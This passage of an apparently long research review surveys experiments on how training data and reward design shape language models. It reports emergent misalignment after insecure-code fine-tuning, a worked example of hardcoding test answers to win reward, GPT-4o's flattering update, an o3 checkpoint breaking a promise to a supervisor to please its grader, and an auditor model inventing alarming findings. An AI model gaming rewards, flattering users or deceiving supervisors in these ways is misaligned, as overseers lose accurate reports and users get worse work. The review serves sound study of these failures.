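The right-hand column is the better evidence, because nobody had written documents to match those scenarios. In those scenarios, the stories of good conduct had a large effect and the stories of bad conduct had none. Most of the benefit remained after the later training on conversations. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on the good stories lowered average ability by up to four percentage points. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well.

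Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the models were too small to work as agents. The cost of training also ruled out repeating each run. Still, the experiment bears on goal autonomy. A model's answer about whether it would resist being shut down may reflect a small fraction of the text it was trained on, so it is poor evidence of a goal that originated in the model.

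*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar result in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. The study trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter of conduct, then on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. Those examples couldn't show the model which motive to adopt, yet it followed the charter 90% of the time. The method worked less well when the training data described a behaviour without giving an example of it.

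Developers can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

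*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material, so bad code alone doesn't explain it. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering. The researchers chose every example but not the result, so a model can depend heavily on people's data without those people controlling what it becomes.

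### Training on text that models wrote

In many of these experiments, models wrote part of the training text, which raises the question of whether they could write all of it. The usual objection is that this would lead to model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation learns from the output of the one before. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

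A very simple generative model shows how this happens. Take 20 measurements from a bell curve with a variance of 100. The model estimates the mean and variance from them and then draws 20 new measurements from its own bell curve. A second model sees only those, and so on. The standard estimate of variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. With $n$ measurements per generation, the expected variance after $k$ generations is

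$$100\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

Now suppose that each new batch joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. The model then has $kn$ measurements at generation $k$, only $n$ of them new, and the expected variance is

$$100\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{nj^2}\right)$$

For $n = 20$ the two procedures give these results:

| Generation | New data replace the old | New data join the old |
|---|---|---|
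| 1 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 92.4 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 92.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 92.0 |

When new data replace the old, the curve shrinks almost to a point, and extreme values disappear first. In language, these would be rare facts and unusual turns of phrase. Correcting the estimate for its bias keeps the average at 100, but a typical chain of models still shrinks. If the old data stay, the losses get smaller so quickly that the variance levels off. They follow the series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which adds up to $\pi^2/6$, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

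*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise reports that, in larger models, collapse doesn't happen if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. Such accumulation is also closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain available. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues instead that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent the damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

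The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse", and *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) tries to clear up the confusion. In the example above, the variance stops falling but never returns to 100, whereas 2,000 real measurements would have given an estimate very close to 100. Synthetic data can therefore be worse than the same amount of real data without causing a continuing decline.

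Developers rarely train models on unselected output from their predecessors. A common method is to have a model rewrite real web pages, for instance as lessons, so that each round of training draws on new human writing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing in such text raised scores by about five points, far more than the variation between repeated runs. The wording of the rewriting prompt mattered most. For most prompts, models with more than a billion parameters wrote hardly any better training text than a one-billion-parameter model. Original web pages remained essential for common sense and variety of language. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a company's paper about its own synthetic dataset, reports that the dataset beat the best earlier synthetic data by two to three points in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

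These are good results for synthetic text, but they don't show that models can be trained without human writing. People wrote the original pages and most of the text that the rewriting models learned from. Problems that a model sets itself and checks with a program are different, because the checking adds information that no earlier text contained.

### Handing the curation to agents

Agents can now do much of the remaining work, which is deciding what to keep. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that select training documents, trained a very small model on each selection, and revised the programs according to the scores. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the winning program's selection reached a CORE score of 27.3, compared with 24.7 for DCLM's filter and 26.1 for random selection. The agents' lead over random selection is about the size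 of the variation between their own three runs. Random selection did so well because the documents came from ClimbMix, which NVIDIA had already curated. The agents' program also picks half of its documents at random.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, asked coding agents to choose 10,000 examples from 665,000 for training a model that answers questions about images. Claude Code averaged 33.7 points, compared with 33.3 for the best published method designed by people and 31.9 for random choice. The researchers counted the best of each agent's ten attempts, which slightly inflates the agents' scores. The agents mostly adjusted proportions and thresholds and rarely tried new kinds of strategy, even when given relevant papers to read. When the instructions required them to adapt a published method at every attempt, one agent combined two ideas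 into a policy that beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

In these experiments, models took over rating pages, writing selection rules and producing much of the added text. People still supplied the judgment behind that work, but earlier and in a more compact form. They wrote the 0-to-5 scale that Llama applied to 460,000 pages, and the prompt that turned web pages into lessons. In *AutoData*, people chose the pool, the document features that the programs could use and the score used to pick the best program. None of the experiments replaced the original human writing.

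## Experiments that change or replace the training objective

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently if they were trained to maximize different quantities. An objective such as a reward rule may fit on one line while the training text runs to trillions of tokens, but every update in reinforcement learning depends on that rule. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with it. For example, a programmer may want correct invoices for every customer, but the trainers can only count passing tests.

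### A proxy that ranks the wrong answer first

Suppose a coding agent can write two repairs for the invoice code. The first looks up the expected totals for the ten invoices in the test suite and returns them. It passes all ten tests but gets only 10% of real invoices right. The second corrects the rounding rule and gets 99% of real invoices right, but it passes only nine tests because a colleague typed the wrong total into the tenth. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first repair earns 1.0 and the second earns 0.9.

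The damage depends on how hard training pushes. Say the starting model writes the real repair 95% of the time. The best policy under the usual objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of the fake repair become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{(1.0-0.9)/\beta}$$

| β | Share of fake repairs | Average reward | Real invoices handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.905 | 95% |
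| 0.1 | 13% | 0.913 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 89% | 0.989 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 1.000 | 10% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Correcting the tenth test would help, but both repairs would then earn 1.0. To distinguish them, the trainers would need hidden tests with other invoices. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases among the things current models routinely do to score well.

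Even an accurate reward doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. In one example, designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences, observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

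### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

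Changing the weights on two signals can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid reply scores $0.9 - 0.4w$ overall and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$. The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.43.

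OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so OpenAI relied on one of its training signals when it decided to release the model. To fix the problem, OpenAI first edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, then began restoring the old model the next day.

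This is a company's account of its own mistake, and the update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Either way, people had given the ratings, set the reward weights and approved the release, and OpenAI still produced a model it had not intended.

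### Whether models learn to please the grader

A capable model might learn something more general than flattery, which is to work out what the scoring process rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, since a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

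1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of news articles, memos and papers.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
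4. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the style.

The measure is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

where $a$ is how often the style appears in the copy whose documents say that the grader likes it and the other authority doesn't, and $b$ is how often it appears in the copy with the preferences swapped. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the experiment described only one authority at a time and failed, because models inferred that the other authorities would agree with it.

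Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that taught capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities at later stages. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

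Another test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

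By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early model to about 4.2 in the late one. The late model's honesty depended more on the grader, but the model was not simply more dishonest. It kept its promise more often than the early model did when, according to its documents, honesty earned the reward. These figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

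Training a model to cheat on tests has a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

It is less clear how general the o3 result is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. One person's course project doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is some evidence that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

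### Why a trait spreads during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that show some trait, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the average rewards of responses with and without it. The average over all responses is $\bar r = pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each response by $1+\eta(r-\bar r)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Adding up the responses that show the trait gives a new share of $p\,[1+\eta(R_1-\bar r)]$. Since $R_1-\bar r = (1-p)(R_1-R_0)$, the change is

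$$\Delta p = \eta\,p(1-p)(R_1-R_0)$$

The trait spreads if responses that show it score higher on average, whether or not the trait caused the higher score. For instance, if correct answers happen to be more verbose, training will also make the model more verbose. A rare trait spreads slowly at first because $p$ is small.

Biologists use "replicator" equations to model competing types in a population. In a neural network, rewarding one response also changes the probability of similar ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation that includes this effect, so a response can become more likely because of rewards given for responses to a different prompt.

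The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.3 on one kind of task and is useless on the others. Guessing what the grader wants raises it by 0.1 on every kind. If training divides its steps equally among $N$ kinds of task, the trick gains an average of $0.3/N$ per step, while guessing still gains 0.1. While both behaviors are rare, guessing therefore spreads faster when $N$ is greater than 3. This assumes that guessing carries over perfectly from one kind of task to another.

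*Physics of RL* simulates a more detailed model of the same competition. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs to win. The essay warns that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as that practising a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help when the model does think about the grader. One commenter points out that arithmetic probably generalises well too. Varied training should therefore favour useful general skills along with reward-seeking, and using the equations to predict which will grow faster requires measurements from real training runs.

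### Written principles and AI judges

All these problems arise with objectives that people designed. Developers have also used machines to supply parts of the objective, mainly because human judgment is slow and expensive.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced a method that replaces human comparisons with a model's. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers according to a written principle and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and a second model picks the one in each pair that better satisfies a principle. The developers use those choices to train the reward model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels. The developers still used human labels to train for helpfulness.

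People also wrote or chose the principles. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. When Anthropic later trained personality traits in a similar way, its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model. Writing and checking principles takes far less work than labelling tens of thousands of answers, but a badly worded principle does more harm than a wrong label because it affects every comparison that uses it.

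*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judging model's scores alone can pass its hidden traits, which nobody wrote down, to the model it trains.

Developers often have to redesign an automated judge's task after seeing how a model exploits it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then gave it yes-or-no rewards for investigating models with a planted behaviour, and it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model worked better, though the researchers also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for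 audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Scoring was automated throughout, but people noticed both failures and changed the judge's task.

### Verifiers and rubrics

A verifier checks whether each answer is correct, so no one has to judge which answer is better. The university lecture *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* describes a method in which the model makes 16 to 64 attempts at a problem, and a program scores each correct attempt 1 and each incorrect one 0. The trainer subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

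The best-known test of this method is R1-Zero, a research model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning 101* explains that DeepSeek trained it using a correctness check on mathematics and code, without human demonstrations, and that long reasoning and self-correction still emerged. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because almost nothing in the reward depended on style. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek added a stage of training on thousands of readable examples. The correctness check in R1-Zero replaced human solutions, but the model still depended on the problems, their correct answers and the human writing in the base model's training data.

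Automatic scoring can also leave out judgments that a person would have made. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments "that humans designed but do not judge", where a program checks only whether the agent completed the task. The agent therefore earns the reward for completing the task even in situations where a human supervisor would presumably have wanted it to stop.

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer that a program can check. For these, developers can use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model reads a question with a reference answer and writes a checklist, marking each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judging model ticks off the items, and the reward is their weighted total:

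$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the best rubric method scored more than 25% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall score. People chose the categories, the weights and the source of the reference answers. Doctors wrote the rubrics HealthBench uses to score answers, so people also decided what counted as success.

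### Reward code written by a model

In robotics, engineers traditionally write the reward as a short program that might, for instance, add points when a robot hand turns an object the right way and subtract points for jerky movement. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave this job to GPT-4. The model received the simulator's source code and a brief description of the task, and wrote 16 reward programs. The researchers' software trained a robot controller with each program and measured how well the controller did the task. GPT-4 then received the best program, along with statistics from the controller's training, and wrote improved versions. This continued for five rounds.

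GPT-4's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Some of the successful ones had little in common with the experts' versions, so GPT-4 was not just copying the usual human solution.

People still supplied the simulators, the tasks and the measure of success. A separate reward is needed because success is often rare at first, and a controller that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A good reward gives credit for partial progress. GPT-4 took over the skilled work of breaking the researchers' goal into steps that earn this credit.

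### Learning rules found by a machine

A reward scores behaviour, and a learning rule determines how the model's parameters change in response. Researchers usually design both, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a learning rule found by a machine. The rule included its own alternative to the value function, the prediction of future reward that many human-designed methods use. It also worked reasonably well on Atari video games, although it was trained only on toy problems.

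A more powerful successor, DiscoRL, followed in 2025. Many agents learn to play games, and a second network provides the rule by which each agent updates itself. The system adjusts this network so that the agents score higher after their updates. It also replaces agents regularly, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as experienced players. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the released rule, Disco103, matched or surpassed human-designed objectives on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter game benchmarks.

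People still made quite a few of the decisions. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, gives many of the settings. DiscoRL's agents had lifetimes of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, and an early version of the rule took about 34.2 billion steps over 57 games to reach its best form. *GREMLIN* shortened the lifetimes to between 100,000 and 1 million steps, mainly to stay within budget, and set the optimiser's step size by hand when testing the learned rules. Most importantly, people chose the games, which came with scores.

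### Whether the regress has an end

In all five approaches, people made higher-level choices and no longer had to do most of the routine work. Roitblat could fairly say that people still define success, but doing so contributes less than structuring the whole problem and requires less knowledge of the solution. The Eureka researchers, for example, could recognise a robot that did its task well without knowing which reward would produce one.

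A machine could in principle take over each higher level too, but evaluating its work would require a further score. One way to end this regress is to let the model score itself without any criteria. Zhong (2026) tried this in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, which the training software used directly.

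Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, using two wordings of the request for a reward. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, another produced hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to say that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a larger model might have behaved more sensibly. A person still chose the prompts, the scale and the training method. But without an outside standard, small random differences between runs grew into different personalities, which is not much like choosing a goal.

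The regress ends more usefully when the answer is a matter of fact. Once the statement and the axioms are fixed, a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a proof checker needs no further judge. Someone still has to decide which statements are worth proving, unless a model sets its own problems.

Evolution shaped organisms without anyone choosing an objective, because those that reproduced left descendants. *Alignment by Socialization* describes similar selection among deployed AI agents, in which customers rehire agents that finish their work and platforms block those that misbehave. These decisions affect which agents stay in use even if nobody writes down an overall objective. For now, people make most of these decisions or design how they are made. If other AI systems took them over, selection could continue without a human judge, and it would favour whatever kept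 an agent in use, whether or not anyone wanted it.

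## Experiments in which models choose their own tasks or goals

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without human solutions, but people still supplied its problems. Some newer training methods have a model write the problems as well. Researchers call this self-play, after systems such as AlphaZero that improve at games by playing against themselves.

### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to propose and to solve exercises about short Python programs. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12. Depending on the exercise, the solver has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from a short description and several inputs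 with their outputs.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The software shows the model a few of its earlier exercises and asks for a different one. (For program-writing exercises, it picks a stored program and asks for new inputs and a description.)
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects it if it crashes, uses packages that could damage the computer, or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, Python's output becomes the correct answer.
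3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Training updates the model on both rewards, and the exercise joins the stored collection.

If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

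A success rate of 0 or 1 earns nothing, and a rate of 0.5 earns 0.5. The solver learns little from an exercise that it always or never gets right, because no attempt is better than the others.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for exercises that the solver rarely gets right. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875. The proposer still has a reason to avoid very hard exercises, because all the attempts might fail. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

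$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the expected reward is 0.13 when the solver's chance of success, $p$, is 0.02, and 0.50 when $p = 0.5$. It peaks at about 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the exercise right roughly a quarter of the time.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested a formula that favours tasks solved about half the time. The formula, $1 - 2|s - 0.5|$, gives a reward of 1 when the success rate $s$ is 0.5 and 0 when it is 0 or 1. R-Zero, a similar system, had used it successfully, but in their experiment it lowered final accuracy by 2%, so favouring tasks of middling difficulty doesn't seem to be essential.

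The main results for *Absolute Zero* come from small open models. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although every exercise was about code. Larger models improved more, by 13.2 points with 14 billion parameters compared with 5.7 points with 3 billion.

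When Zhao and colleagues asked the model for exercises without training it to propose better ones, the average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on fresh exercises with reliable answers rather than from learning which exercises to choose.

The "zero" in the name refers to the exercises. People still supplied the following:

- the pretrained model, and all the human writing behind it
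- the three types of exercise
- Python as the checker, and the list of forbidden packages
- the prompts for proposing and solving
- the reward formula
- one starting program, which returned its input unchanged (the model could have started without it)

The model chose individual exercises, but it couldn't decide to practise something other than Python.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether self-play had taught models anything new. They gave the original and trained models up to $k$ attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The trained models did better when $k$ was small. The originals did slightly better when $k$ was large, though that difference could be chance. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, but can't lead it to solutions the original model would never write. Their argument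 applies only to solutions with a probability of zero, and a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A longer series of gradually harder exercises might get further than theirs did with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Self-play without a Python checker

Python can't check open-ended work such as essays, so self-play on these tasks needs a different judge. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, which reads a source document and writes a marking scheme for each task. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by up to 10.4 points on open-ended benchmarks and did at least as well as models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts.

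*J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge, using pairs of answers ranked by how the model produced them. The solver's answer always ranks above the proposer's, and an answer that the solver builds up from parts ranks above one it writes in one go. *J-Zero* kept improving for at least ten rounds, while competing methods got worse after two. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero also stops improving after a few rounds.

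The claim in *SCOPE* and *J-Zero* to need no data is true only in a narrow sense. *SCOPE* takes its tasks from existing documents, and in *J-Zero* researchers decided which ways of producing an answer count as better. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes other self-play methods that use labelled examples or documents to guide the proposer.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to tasks with many steps. The proposer explores an environment and combines subtasks into longer tasks. Its reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in eight attempts. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to earn the proposer a reward, which pushes the proposer towards longer tasks.

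All of these methods start from a model trained on human writing. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead start two models from random parameters. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs produce. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second model's predictions of natural data improved predictably as the researchers used more computation. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept, and the model is still far from being a useful assistant. People also designed the search for useful programs.

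### Judging which tasks are interesting

A task can be the right difficulty for a model and still not be worth practicing. A model that has learned to add four-digit numbers could move on to five digits, then six, and never learn anything else. Researchers in open-ended learning want systems that keep finding worthwhile new tasks indefinitely, and some use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

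In OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model proposes a task for a simulated robot and writes the simulator code for it. The model then judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. If it is, a controller trains on the task, and the result goes into an archive that the model uses when proposing later tasks.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, explain that such systems rely on the idea that language models have absorbed human notions of interestingness from their training data. If that is right, human judgment still guides the systems, although nobody has to judge individual tasks. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has produced impressive results, but point out that its developers hadn't tested whether models choose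 goals as people do.

### Agents with no task

A proposer in self-play has to produce a certain kind of exercise, but some researchers give an agent tools and memory, assign no task, and record what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note in one cycle became the starting point for the next. Agents could store notes and message a human operator, but they couldn't act on anything else.

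Szeider found that some agents gave themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some philosophised about their own nature. The table shows how many runs followed each of these three patterns.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
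| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It proposed adding a repellent scent to an ant-based search algorithm, analysed a simple version mathematically, and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the code, so it traced it step by step and found four bugs.

If every run fell into one of the three patterns at random, there would be only about a 2% chance of three or more of the six models each showing a single pattern in all of their runs. The differences between models are therefore probably real. But Szeider drew the patterns from these same 18 runs and used settings that limit how much a model's output varies, so the paper's description of some models as "deterministic" is too strong.

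The agents also received more human input than "left alone" suggests. The system prompt allowed them to do what they wanted, but it also described each one as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. The operator answered messages, and the replies sometimes changed an agent's direction. When an Opus 4.1 agent described its exchanges with the operator as a game and asked about winning, the operator replied that the game wasn't infinite "since I'm mortal". The agent then developed a theory about how limited time creates meaning.

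In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B file tools and a long-term memory, and had it set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. When it failed to record a finished task, it sometimes set itself the same task again.

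A much larger study found less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic records from public services, such as a hospital's staffing plans or a city's budget proposals. The folders contained problems that an agent could find and work on, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. In 1,800 runs, the prompt set no task ("Do what you want", for example). The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

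In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The software gave it no way to ask for one, so the study counts these runs as inactive even if the agent would have asked. Results also ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, which mostly wrote filler. Szeider's agents seemed much busier, perhaps because their prompt pushed them to explore and the software kept restarting them.

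Most of the ten models were small or old. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only one prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing". It worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of runs, but in 35% of runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

Training agents on assigned tasks may make them worse at exploring when they have no task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured the share of an environment's important places, objects and states that an agent discovered without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% after.

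### Longer runs

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for 30 minutes. In one overnight session, it was given no task and chose from routines its developers had already written, which included checking the system and improving its own tools. The developers had also ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The setup is much like a script that starts a coding agent whenever a test fails overnight.

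In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with access to online services and no assigned tasks. Each call to the model used part of a fixed monthly budget, and running out counted as death. At first the software woke the agents every five minutes, so one of them spent most of its money on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, that agent named itself sami and rewrote its description of itself as a greeting to whichever version woke up next.

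According to the project, the agents gradually did more on their own initiative, became more distinct from one another and earned some outside income. During those weeks, however, people created their accounts, repaired failures and added tools, often because the agents had asked for them. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the agents' experience and how much from what the researchers changed.

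### Choosing among six potions

Molinaro and colleagues compared models with people directly, using a game in which the player chooses a goal before every attempt. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order, and some recipes share hidden structure. The player picks a potion as the goal, chooses the ingredients and learns whether the recipe was right.

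Players made 12 practice attempts at assigned potions, then 144 attempts at potions of their choice. In a surprise test, they then had to try making every potion four times. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so those who learned several did so largely out of interest. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times on a text version of the game. Other researchers had trained one of the models, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people.

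To measure variety, Molinaro and colleagues calculated the entropy of each player's choices:

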